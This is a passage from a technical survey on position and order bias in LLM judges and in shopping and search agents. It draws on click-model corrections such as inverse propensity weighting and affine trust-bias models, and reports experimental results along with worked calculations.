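| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −5.5 | −50.0 |

The masked tokens could not take attention away from the useful ones, so competition for attention cannot explain these losses. Only the distance between the information and the question had changed. This is a problem for a simple version of the graded reading, in which a text counts for less only when it receives a smaller share of attention. A more flexible version could account for the losses if distance changes how the model divides its attention among the useful tokens.

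Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone harms performance, but their masked experiment better supports a claim about the distance between the information and the question. In a separate test, they put the information right next to the question, with the blank spaces before both. Performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, but in this test the model could attend to the spaces. Neither experiment masks the extra tokens while keeping the distance short.

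The larger commercial models in the study held up better. GPT-4o's score fell by about 7 points on the mathematics problems with 30,000 blank tokens and did not fall on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0's score on the mathematics problems improved. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved choosing between answers.

### From lost accuracy to a favoured place

A judge that becomes less accurate in a long prompt need not favour either answer. Suppose that length shrinks every quality gap the judge perceives by a factor c. Then

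log-odds that the first wins = c × gap + b

If b is zero and c falls from 1 to 0.5, an answer that is better by 2 in log-odds wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, whether it comes first or second. The judge makes more mistakes, and if it samples its verdicts at random, repeated verdicts on the same pair will also differ more often, but neither change favours either position.

However, lost accuracy can enlarge an existing order effect. In the earlier example, where b was 0.405, moving an answer from second place to first raised its chance of winning by about 0.09 at a gap of 2. If length halves the perceived gap while b stays the same, the increase is about 0.16, because the same bias has a larger effect when the judge perceives less difference in quality. An experimenter might see the order effect grow in long prompts and conclude that the judge had stopped reading one answer, although the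 bias towards first place hadn't changed.

Two more conditions must hold before a long input can create primacy or recency where there was none. The loss must affect one place more than the other, for instance because the first answer is further from the verdict. The judge must also respond in some way to using one answer less well. If it gives less weight to both the strengths and the flaws of that answer, the favoured place depends on quality, as in the graded reading. If it falls back on whichever answer it processed better, it favours the same place every time. The results of Du and colleagues concern only the first condition.

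The distances in ordinary judging are also much shorter than those in Du's experiments. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the first is only about 500 tokens further from the verdict than the second. Adding 3,750 masked tokens, which moved all of the necessary information away from the question, lowered Llama's scores by 2 to 11 points and Mistral's by 2 to 7. Probably only a small part of this loss would affect one of two ordinary answers and not the other, which fits the weak effect of length in swap tests. The risk is greater when a judge compares two long reports or two records of an agent's work.

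An experiment on judges could test this by placing the same irrelevant text between the two answers in one version and before both in another. The total length would be equal, but only the first version would increase the distance between the first answer and the verdict. Running each version with the answers in both orders, using pairs of good answers and pairs of poor ones, would show whether distance creates a preference, and whether an answer is hurt or helped when the judge uses it less.

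## Agents that choose which items to open

In a swap test, the prompt contains the full text of every candidate. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a search or opening a page. It often starts with only a list of short descriptions, opens some of the items, and then answers or buys. If it never opens the eighth item, that item's full text never enters the prompt, and the examination hypothesis can hold literally. The software that runs the agent can also log each opening, so researchers don't need an eye tracker to see what it examined.

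### What shopping agents open

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, and compared them with field data on human shoppers. They analysed separately which listings the agents inspected and which they chose. The agents searched more extensively than people. They were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, as people are, but the effect of rank was smaller. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect the listings in the middle.

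The position-based model can represent that dip because it allows any examination probability at any rank. The cascade model and Chapelle and Zhang's extension of it can't, because in both a user reads down the list and stops somewhere, and so can't examine rank 10 more often than rank 5. At least some of the agents therefore weren't working down the list until they found something good enough.

Wadi and Ma compare the dip to the lost-in-the-middle effect. If an agent has the whole list in its prompt when it decides what to open, it is choosing among short texts that the model has already processed, so its choice could show the same kind of order effect as a judge's. The agent would then leave the middle listings unexamined because of a bias in choosing, which the examination hypothesis doesn't explain.

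Even in people, the reasons for examining some items rather than others are hard to separate. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* reports experiments in which people searched prominent products more, both because lower positions took more effort to search and because people had beliefs about where searching would be worthwhile. Randomising the rankings for a short time did not separate the two reasons. A log of the items an agent opened also shows what it examined but not why.

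An agent can also examine only part of an item and miss the fact that matters. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, in which eight models had to request each fact about some coffee products separately. Given a vaguely worded goal, they chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each one cost a simulated $10. They often didn't ask for the package's weight. With a precise goal, the figures were 94% and 83%. The experiment did not test the effect of position.

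In the ranking experiment, position also affected which listing the agents chose, mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. A correction for position estimated at one effort level may therefore be wrong for the same model at another.

### Stopping on the first page

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of missed examination. Its simulated marketplaces have exactly one best product for each request, and its five hardest tasks each have 2,112 products on 88 result pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs on a neutral version of the site, but in none of 50 runs on a version that promoted other products. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Pages average 24 products, so it left about 99%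 of the catalogue unseen.

The promoted version also changed badges, discounts and the way prices appeared, so ranking may not account for the whole drop. But an intervention by Li and colleagues suggests that stopping early accounted for much of it. They gave the agent a tool for checking, before it bought anything, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing facts could change its decision. With this tool alone, the agent bought the best product in 66.7% of runs, compared with 13.3% when the prompt told it to search broadly and verify its choice but it had no tool. Some of the tool's benefit may have come from checking facts, but simply having it available could also lead the agent to search more widely.

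### Order effects after opening

An agent can also open the right item and still choose according to position. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events. The first page of search results contained one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu swapped only the two supporting documents. The agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

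Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For the tenth, the direction of the effect is uncertain because of missing responses. The logs show that the models made these mistakes in different ways. The table's last three columns cover only the runs in which the misleading document came first.

| Agent | Increase in wrong answers when the misleading document came first | Runs in which it opened the correct document | Wrong after opening it | Wrong without opening it |
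|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 points | 58 of 200 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 points | 175 of 199 | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 points | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |

MiniMax M2.5 left the correct document unopened in only 19 of 200 runs, so failure to open it can explain at most about 10 of the 66 points. In most of its mistakes, the model had opened the correct document. When that document came first, the model answered wrongly only about 3% of the time, so the mistakes depended on order.

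Claude Opus 5 looks like the opposite case, since it made all its mistakes without opening the correct document. But Xiao and Yu let the agent choose whether to open that document, so it may have done so mainly when it was already less likely to accept the first document's answer. The search results also included nine-word snippets that often revealed which answer a document supported, so the agent saw part of a document even without opening it.

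When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence in the prompt, they detected an order effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. This may not mean that order matters only when an agent has to search, because the prompt contained five full documents, probably more evidence than most agents gathered for themselves. Xiao and Yu do not treat this version as equal in difficulty to the search task. If the extra evidence made the right answer obvious, the order-shift model would also predict almost no effect.

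Li and colleagues measured both stages for a single product. They moved a product that was not the best choice from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top. The agent visited the product's page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it, while purchases rose from 0 to 48. The 15 extra visits can explain at most 15 of those purchases, which leaves at least 33 unexplained.

Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changes how the agent treats a product it has seen. The sponsored label probably did not attract the agent, since other shopping agents tend to avoid sponsored products. But the agent may have bought the product because it stopped before finding a better one. In that case, its failure to examine the rival products would still explain the purchase. A researcher therefore needs the log for every product, not just the one that moved.

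### Why correcting for inspection may not be enough

Suppose an agent always opens the listing at rank 1 and opens the one at rank 5 in half of its sessions. Listing A is at rank 1, and the agent buys it 30% of the times it opens it. Listing B is better, and at rank 1 the agent would buy it 36% of the times it opened it. But B is at rank 5, and the lower rank reduces that rate by a third, to 24%.

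| | Listing A, rank 1 | Listing B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in which the agent opens it | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of purchase after opening | 30% | 24% |
| Purchases per session | 30% | 12% |
| Purchases divided by share opened | 30% | 24% |
| After also correcting for the choice effect | 30% | 36% |

Dividing by the share of sessions in which the agent opened each listing removes the inspection effect, but the worse listing still comes first because B's 24% includes the choice effect. Only a second correction, dividing by two thirds, restores the right order.

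A researcher can read the 50% directly from the log but has to estimate the two thirds. They could do this by showing the same listing at both ranks and comparing how often the agent buys it after opening it. Those sessions may not be comparable, because if the agent opens rank 5 only when it dislikes the listings above, it will be unusually willing to buy what it finds there. That would hide some of the choice effect. A cleaner method is to give the agent full information about every listing, in random order. This removes the inspection effect, so any remaining order effect arises when the agent chooses.

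### When every listing is in view

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one. The screenshot contained all the information, so there were no product pages to open. The researchers ran about 500 trials for each of eight product types, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

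They fitted a model in which each row and column adds a constant to a product's score, and the chance of a purchase is proportional to the exponential of that score. This extends the order-shift model from pairs to a grid. For eight products that differ only in position, their estimates imply these chances of being chosen:

| Agent and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
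| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three agents favoured the top row but different columns. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, so updating a model can reverse the effect. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

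An agent might overlook part of a screenshot, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list. Position still mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring the first place and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. The favoured place also varies in other experiments. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that order effects in shopping agents differ in size and direction between models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) finds that Claude favoured the second item when choosing between software tools.

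Newer models can still show large order effects. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* tested nine models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, on shelves of ten products. One product was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating and an implausibly low price. Overall, the models bought it 65% of the time when it came first and 34% when it came anywhere else. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts.

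However, long lists don't always produce large order effects. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias when choosing from 48 titles in random order, while people showed more. The paper suggests that people may not have explored the whole list.

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, tries to infer from a model's choices alone whether it read the options. It calls a model "position-locked" if its rate of choosing by position is below 15% or above 85%, and treats this as a failure to engage with the options. Five small models were position-locked at temperature zero. Llama 3.2 1B chose by position every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 88.2% of the time.

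As with judges, a strong preference for one position in the list would produce the same choices. At higher temperatures, the locked models either stayed locked or made noisy choices that depended little on the options' attributes. The models may well have made little use of what they read, but without a log of openings, researchers can't distinguish that from a failure to read. Researchers can measure examination when an agent opens pages, but when a model has the whole list in its prompt, they can only infer examination from a theory of how the model chooses.

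### Text that never reaches the model

Judges can also miss material because the surrounding software removes it. *CodeTracer* (2026), a paper on tracing the work of coding agents, includes a template for an evaluating agent that reads files by running commands. If a command returns 10,000 characters or more, the software shows the agent the first 5,000 and, judging by its count of omitted characters, the last 5,000. The software also warns it and suggests a command with a shorter output.

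Suppose such an agent prints two answers of 8,000 characters each with one command. It sees the first 5,000 characters of the first answer and the last 5,000 of the second. If an answer's main argument is at the end, the agent sees it only when that answer is printed second. Swapping the answers could therefore change the verdict even if the agent had no preference for either position. With three such answers, the agent would see none of the middle one. It could print the missing text with another command, and anyone reading the log could see whether it did.

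A ranker that processes a long list in overlapping windows can produce an order effect even if it reads every passage and has no position bias within a window, because passages that start lower go through more comparisons. Suppose it sorts 100 passages, 20 at a time, starting from the bottom and moving up ten places after each step. To reach the final top ten, a passage that starts in the bottom ten has to finish in the top half of nine successive windows, while one that starts in the top ten has to do so only once. If a good passage has a 95% chance of finishing in the top half of each window, independently of the other windows, it reaches the final top ten 95% of the time from the top but only 63% of the time from the bottom.

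## Why inverse propensity weighting does not carry over directly

If a shopping agent opens a listing in only half of its sessions, dividing the listing's purchase count by one half corrects for the sessions in which the agent never saw the page. Inverse propensity weighting, the standard correction for clicks, works the same way. Language-model judges also favour some positions over others, but the same division does not correct their bias, for a reason that researchers had already found when studying clicks.

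### The estimator and its conditions

Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as one divided by the probability that the user examined the item at its rank. For an item that appears in N searches, at rank k in a given search,

estimated relevance = (1 ÷ N) × sum over the searches of [click ÷ examination(k)]

where click is 1 if the user clicked on the item and 0 if not. Under the position-based model, the expected value of each term is

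examination(k) × relevance ÷ examination(k) = relevance

and the average of N such terms has the same expected value, whatever ranks the item appeared at.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used inverse propensity weighting to estimate, from clicks on an old ranking, how far down a new ranking would put the relevant results. The estimate sums over clicked results only, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether an unclicked result was irrelevant or unseen.

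Vardasbi and colleagues list three conditions for this to work:

1. The click model is true. This includes the assumption that rank has no further effect once a user has examined an item, which Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, state as a separate requirement.
2. The researcher knows the propensities. A common factor doesn't matter, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of items unchanged. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could do a lot, since it gives a few clicks enormous weights.
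3. No propensity is zero. An item that nobody sees gets no clicks, and no weight can bring them back.

Inverse propensity weighting can still order items correctly when users make ordinary mistakes. If people click on 90% of the relevant items they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones at every rank, dividing the click rate by the examination probability gives 0.1 + 0.8 × relevance, which is the wrong value but preserves the order of the items. The method has also worked on a live search engine for scientific articles, where a ranker that Joachims and colleagues trained on 21 days of weighted clicks significantly outperformed the site's hand-crafted one.

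A judge that reads every candidate has an examination probability of 1 at every position, so it meets the second and third conditions better than any search user. But dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the weighted verdicts still contain the whole order effect. The first condition fails. Weighting makes up for missing judgments, whereas the order effect shifts the judge's verdict on a pair it has read.

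### Trust bias and the added term

Trust bias is the closest precedent in the click literature. Vardasbi and colleagues adopt a model from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that it fitted real searches of emails and stored files better than position bias alone. Let h(k) be the chance that a user who examines a relevant item at rank k accepts it, and f(k) the chance that she accepts an irrelevant one by mistake. Then

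P(click) = examination(k) × [h(k) × relevance + f(k) × (1 − relevance)]

Collecting the terms gives

P(click) = α_k × relevance + β_k

with α_k = examination(k) × [h(k) − f(k)] and β_k = examination(k) × f(k). Mathematicians call this an affine function of relevance, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero.

Even if the examination probability is 1 at every rank, α_k and β_k still depend on rank through h and f. For their simulations, Vardasbi and colleagues approximated the values that Agarwal's group had inferred from real users, using h(k) = 1 − (k + 1)/100 for relevant items and f(k) = f(1)/k for irrelevant ones. With f(1) at 0.35, the milder of the two levels they report, a user who examines an irrelevant item clicks on it 35% of the time at rank 1 and 7% of the time at rank 5. For a relevant item, the figures are 98% and 94%.

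Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no choice of propensities can undo this. A weighting scheme that always ranks the more relevant of two items higher must give equally relevant items the same score. Suppose one item is at rank 1 and another is at rank 5. If both are irrelevant, their click rates are 0.35 and 0.07, so the weighted rates are equal only if the propensity at rank 1 is five times the propensity at rank 5. If both are relevant, the click rates are 0.98 and 0.94, and the ratio must be about 1.04. The researcher has to fix the propensities before knowing which case applies, so one of the two comparisons will be wrong. The only exception is when rank multiplies h and f by the same factor, which Vardasbi and colleagues consider too unlikely to rely on.

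Joachims and colleagues had written that propensities from a suitable click model could account for trust bias too. That turned out to be wrong, because a weight can change how much a click counts but can't remove the clicks an item would have received even if it had no merit.

The correction that does work subtracts those clicks first:

corrected click = (click − β_k) ÷ α_k

Its expected value is (α_k × relevance + β_k − β_k) ÷ α_k, which equals the relevance. Unlike a plain weight, it gives a negative value to an item that users don't click. At rank 1 in the example, where α is 0.63 and β is 0.35, a missing click counts as −0.56. At rank 5, where α is 0.87 and β is 0.07, it counts as only −0.08, because an item there gets few undeserved clicks.

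For example, item A might be at rank 1 with a relevance of 40%, and item B at rank 5 with a relevance of 50%.

| | Item A, rank 1 | Item B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 40% | 50% |
| Click rate if every user examines both | 60.2% | 50.5% |
| Click rate if only one user in five examines rank 5 | 60.2% | 10.1% |
| That rate divided by the examination probability | 60.2% | 50.5% |
| After the affine correction | 40% | 50% |

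Plain weighting recovers the click rates the items would have if everyone examined them, but the worse item still ranks first by those rates. A judge's verdicts already correspond to the second row, so weighting does not correct them any further.

In simulations on two public ranking datasets, Vardasbi and colleagues found that the affine correction beat plain weighting in every setting once there were more than a million training clicks, but did about the same or slightly worse with few clicks. The correction remained effective when they estimated α and β from the clicks, even though some of the estimates were inaccurate.

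### Propensities that measure something else

Someone who rejects the claim that a judge's propensities are all 1 could estimate them from its verdicts. For search engines, Joachims and colleagues swap the result at rank 1 with one at a lower rank and compare how often users click on the first result in each position. Under the position-based model, the ratio of the two click rates is the examination probability at the lower rank relative to rank 1. On their live search engine, the smallest ratio in the first 21 ranks was about 0.12.

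The procedure will also produce a ratio for a judge, but that ratio is an examination probability only if the swap changes nothing except examination. In the example above, moving an irrelevant item from rank 1 to rank 5 lowers its click rate from 35% to 7%, a ratio of 0.2. For a relevant item, the ratio is 0.96. Neither ratio measures examination, because everyone in the example examines both ranks.

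Repeating the swap with both good and poor items tests the examination model. If examination caused the order effect, both kinds of item would give the same ratio, so a mismatch shows that model is wrong. The test can't confirm the model, because a preference that multiplied every item's chances by the same factor would also give equal ratios.

### Judges that approve or score each item

The affine model carries over most directly to a judge that reads a list and approves or rejects each item separately. Here "relevance" becomes the probability that a careful human would approve the item, and the judge's two kinds of error take the place of h and f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, arrive at the same equation with no mention of position. Their judge labels single answers as correct or incorrect, and

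share approved = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share correct + (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge approves a correct answer, and specificity is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the judge wrongly approves 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, α is 0.6 and β is 0.3. The raw approval rate is then too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more are. The correction is again to subtract β from the raw rate and divide by α. Lee and colleagues trace this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect medical tests.

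To correct for order, researchers would have to measure both error rates separately at each place in the list, which requires human labels. In one setting that Lee and colleagues examine, narrowing the uncertainty to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. But the labels don't depend on place, so researchers could reuse the same 200 answers at every place and would only need more calls to the judge.

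The affine form can also represent a reversal that a plain examination probability can't. If a judge approves 95% of good items and 5% of poor ones in first place, but 85% and 15% in second, good items do better in first place and poor ones do better in second. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in forced choices, but the resemblance is only suggestive because no published study seems to have fitted this model to a judge's approvals.

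Numerical scores need the subtraction too. If appearing first adds half a point, an 8 becomes 8.5 and a 4 becomes 4.5, and dividing by a single number cannot restore both. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) extends models of examination and trust bias to continuous feedback, though it covers user behaviour, not judges.

Neighbouring items, which shifted GPT-4's scores in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, are harder to correct for. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) shows that α and β may depend on the other items, as they do in the cascade model, but not on the relevance of the item being measured. A correction for neighbours is therefore possible in principle, but in practice the researcher would need separate error rates for every kind of list and would have to know how good the neighbours were.

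### Why pairwise verdicts need another form

When a judge must name one winner, the affine correction usually fails as well. Oosterhuis gives a general reason. A correction that works on one outcome at a time can produce only two values in a given place, one for a click and another for no click. Its average is therefore

P(click) × value for a click + (1 − P(click)) × value for no click

which is a straight line in the click probability. Such a correction can recover relevance only if the click probability was itself a straight-line function of relevance.

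His example of a case where this fails could describe a pairwise judge. A user considers every item first, then chooses each with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of all the items. If the rival's relevance is 0.1, an item wins 50% of the time with a relevance of 0.1, 75% with 0.3 and 90% with 0.9. Relevance rises by 0.2 and then by 0.6, but the win rate rises by 25 points and then by only 15. This mismatch occurs even without an order effect.

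Under the order-shift model, inverse propensity weighting fails even if the goal is only to estimate the candidate's win rate without an order effect, rather than its relevance. If first place multiplies the odds by 1.5, win rates of 10%, 50% and 90% become about 14%, 60% and 93%. Undoing this takes divisors of about 1.43, 1.20 and 1.03, so no single divisor works. A linear correction fails too, because a straight line through the first two points would put the third above 100%.

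The inverse factor does work on odds. A 93% win rate means odds of 13.5 to 1, and dividing by 1.5 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. But this requires a win probability for each pair, since a single verdict has no odds to adjust. The researcher also has to correct each pair before averaging. Averaging the 14% and the 93% and then dividing the odds by 1.5 gives about 44%, but the right answer is 50%.

The affine correction would be exactly right for one kind of pairwise judge, the kind that the examination hypothesis describes. In the missed-examination formula, the first candidate's win rate is π times its fair win rate plus (1 − π)·q, so α is π and β is (1 − π)·q. With π = 0.8 and q = 1, a 60% win rate between equals is corrected to (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.8, or 50%. Plain weighting would fail even here, because of the false wins. Applying the same correction to a judge with a constant shift turns a 3% win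 rate into about −21%, which is impossible. The right formula therefore depends on the cause of the order effect, and the wrong one may not always produce an obviously impossible result.

A tempting alternative is to use two factors for each place, one for wins and another for losses. Oosterhuis found that assumption in Unbiased LambdaMART, a method for learning from clicks, where it applies to clicks and non-clicks. He showed that it rules out any bias. The two probabilities must add up to one, so

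t⁺ × relevance + t⁻ × (1 − relevance) = 1

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the two factors at a given place. If items with two different relevances appear there, the equation can hold for both only if each factor is 1. The same algebra applies to wins and losses, because every forced choice has to produce one or the other.

The remaining option is to fit a model of the whole choice that estimates candidate qualities and place effects together. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on the behaviour that fitted models can handle, but no general guarantee either. In his four-item example, A and B swap between the top two ranks while C and D swap between the bottom two. Even if the click rates and the top rank's examination probability are known exactly, the data determine the relevance of A and B but only the ratio of C's relevance to D's. Whether a model can separate quality from place therefore depends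 on which candidates appeared in which places.

### Two meanings of propensity

In click models, a propensity is the probability that an item is examined, but in experiments the word usually means the probability that a subject receives a particular treatment. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) notes that in a randomised trial the experimenter knows and controls this probability. For a language-model judge, the treatment is an answer's position in the prompt. If a coin toss decides which answer comes first, each answer's assignment propensity for first place is one half, regardless of whether the judge skips the second answer, disfavours it or favours the letter A.

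Assignment propensities matter most when they are unequal. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, Claude v1 mostly appeared second and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model mostly appeared first. A bias towards either position then helps one model and hurts the other, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't correct this.

Two equally good models, A and B, might each win 60% of their comparisons when they come first and 40% when they come second. If A comes first in 20 of 100 comparisons and B in 80, A wins 44 and B wins 56. Inverse propensity weighting can correct this by multiplying each win by one half divided by the assignment propensity. A's 12 wins from first place are multiplied by 2.5 and its 32 wins from second place by 0.625, which gives 30 + 20 = 50 wins. The same calculation gives B 50.

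Weighting by the inverse of a model's probability of being assigned to each place is also inverse propensity weighting, and it carries over to judges without a theory of how they work. However, each model must have some chance of appearing in each place. If a model never came first, its assignment propensity for that place is zero, and weighting cannot supply the missing data. The order must also be unrelated to the difficulty of the comparisons. A coin toss ensures this, but an inherited dataset may not. If a model tended to come second against its strongest opponents, reweighting would mix the effect of place with the strength of the opposition.

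### What averaging over random order removes

Oosterhuis and de Rijke show what happens to the affine model when a system varies its rankings. An item's expected click rate becomes

average α × relevance + average β

where the averages run over the places in which the item appears. In a fully random order, all items have the same two averages, so place no longer favours any of them. If items A and B from the earlier table each spend half their time at rank 1 and half at rank 5, and everyone examines both, the averages are 0.75 and 0.21. A gets a click 51% of the time and B 58.5%. B now comes first, as it should, but both rates are too high and the difference between them is 7.5 points instead of 10. Averaging removes the unfairness between items and leaves the distortion of the scale.

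The same is true of pairs. In the order-shift model, a candidate that is better by 2 in log-odds should win 88% of the time. If being placed first adds 4 to a candidate's log-odds, the better candidate wins 99.8% of the time when it is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 56%, which still identifies the better candidate but makes its lead look much smaller.

That the better candidate stays ahead doesn't depend on the shift being constant. Two win probabilities average more than one half whenever their log-odds add up to more than zero. In the graded reading, where each place has its own weight, a candidate's log-odds in the two orders add up to

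[a(1) + a(2)] × (its score − the other's score)

so the candidate with the higher score has the higher average, however unequal the weights are.

All this holds for probabilities, but not for the verdicts of a judge that always gives its more probable one. In the example above, such a judge would pick whichever candidate came first. The average would be exactly 50%, and the verdicts would contain no information about which candidate was better, so randomising the order couldn't recover the judge's preference.

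Randomising the order also does not remove biases that move with the candidate, such as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style. It cancels a preference for the letter A if the letter stays with the position, but not if it moves with the answer. The order of the scores in a rubric, which Xu and colleagues found to affect single-answer judges, must be randomised separately. If each pair appears in only one random order, the order still shifts each verdict, and these shifts act as noise that averages out over many pairs. Showing each pair in both orders balances the shifts within the pair.

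### Using judges to estimate what people examine

Judges can also help with the original problem. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* uses a judge's scores to estimate how often people examine each place on a page of Viator, a travel-booking site. GPT-4o-mini scored the results of 8,439 logged searches from 0 to 100 for relevance, one at a time. For items with the same score s, the estimate is

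examination(p) = click rate at place p, given s ÷ click rate at the top place, given s

averaged over all the scores. This spares the site from shuffling results in front of real customers.

The formula assumes that people always examine the top place, which mostly sets the scale. It also assumes that, among items with the same score, relevance doesn't depend on place. This stronger assumption fails if the site's ranking system uses information that the judge lacks. Suppose that items with a score of 80 have a true relevance of 0.30 at the top and 0.20 lower down, because the ranking system ranks the better ones higher. If people examine the lower place 60% of the time, the formula estimates 0.6 × 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 40%.

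As a check, the paper estimates examination separately from items with excellent, good and fair scores, and the three curves nearly coincide. This is also some evidence against strong trust bias, which would normally make the ratio differ between good and poor items. The check provides little evidence about very poor items, because the site shows too few of them, and it would miss any hidden difference in relevance that was the same in all three groups.

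The estimates pick up effects of the page's grid layout that a simple decline with rank would miss. In the second row, for instance, estimated examination rises by roughly 10% from the third column to the fourth. A ranker trained with these propensities matched the site's existing one on a standard measure and did about 2% better on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions. Both comparisons used logged data, so they don't show how customers would respond to the new ranking.

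## Corrections tried on judges, and how well they work

Inverse propensity weighting fails on a judge's win rates, but a related correction that divides the judge's odds does work. This and most other corrections that researchers have tried on judges need at least some comparisons in both orders. They differ in how they combine the results, and therefore in what they assume causes the order effect.

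### Removing a constant shift

Seen from candidate A's side, Davidson and Beaver's order-shift model is

log-odds that A wins = score(A) − score(B) + b, when A comes first

log-odds that A wins = score(A) − score(B) − b, when A comes second

Take the log-odds that the judge picks A in each order. The quality gap is half their sum, and the position bias, b, is half their difference. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.201, so the gap is about 0.79 and b is about 0.59. A gap of 0.79 corresponds to a win rate of about 69% without position bias, while the average of 80% and 55% is 67.5%.

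The two answers differ more as b grows. In the earlier example, with a gap of 2 and a shift of 4, the plain average was 56%, but half the sum of the log-odds gives the correct probability, 88%.

With a b of 0.59, the first of two equally good answers wins 64.4% of the time and the second wins 35.6%. Dividing win rates by these shares, as if they were propensities, does not correct for order. For answer A, which wins 80% of the time when it is first and 55% when it is second, the division gives 0.80 ÷ 0.644 = 1.24 and 0.55 ÷ 0.356 = 1.54, which are impossible win rates because they exceed 1. Doubling both shares would bring the results below 1 without changing the ratio of propensities, which is all that matters for ranking. But A's corrected rate would then be 62% when it is first and 77% when it is second, although it should be the same in both orders.

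The division works if we apply it to both candidates and then rescale the results to sum to 1. When A comes first, A gets 0.80 ÷ 0.644 = 1.24 and B gets 0.20 ÷ 0.356 = 0.56, so A's share of the total is 69%. It is also 69% when A comes second. Rescaling keeps only the ratio of the two numbers, so with A first the correction divides A's original odds by 64.4 ÷ 35.6, which is the same as subtracting b from the log-odds.

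PriDe, a method that Chujie Zheng and colleagues presented in 2024 for multiple-choice questions, estimates the prior probability that a model gives to each option slot, divides the model's answer probabilities by that prior and rescales them to add up to one. Only a small sample of questions has to be shown in several orders to estimate the prior. If a researcher used 50 of 1,000 pairs to estimate it, the test would take 1,050 calls to the judge, compared with 2,000 for showing every pair in both orders. This assumes that the prior is the same for the other 950 pairs.

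So a propensity-like division can correct a judge, but this doesn't make the shares examination probabilities. The judge in the example would produce the same 80% and 55% if, in a quarter of cases, it picked the first answer without comparing the two. The affine correction would then be the right one, and A's fair win rate would be 0.55 ÷ 0.75, or about 73%. The same two win rates therefore give 69% or 73%, depending on what causes the order effect.

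### When the data reveal the shift

If a dataset shows each pair in only one order, a researcher can't compare win rates across the two orders. If an answer wins 80% of the time when shown first, the gap could be 1.39 with no order effect, or 0.79 with an order effect b of 0.59. *BayesJudge* proves that showing the same pair in both orders separates the gap from the order effect, provided that the judge's order effect is a single constant.

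Cai and colleagues prove that b can be estimated from some datasets even if no pair appears twice. Suppose the judge sees A before B and picks A 73% of the time, sees B before C and picks B 73% of the time, and sees C before A and picks C 45% of the time. The log-odds are 1.0, 1.0 and −0.2, which add up to 1.8. The quality gaps, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, add up to zero, so 1.8 is three times b, and b is 0.6.

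A common benchmark design fails this test because every new model appears first and the same baseline model always appears second, which leaves no loops. However many verdicts researchers collect, they can't tell whether the judge favours the first position or the baseline is weak. A few comparisons in the reverse order solve the problem.

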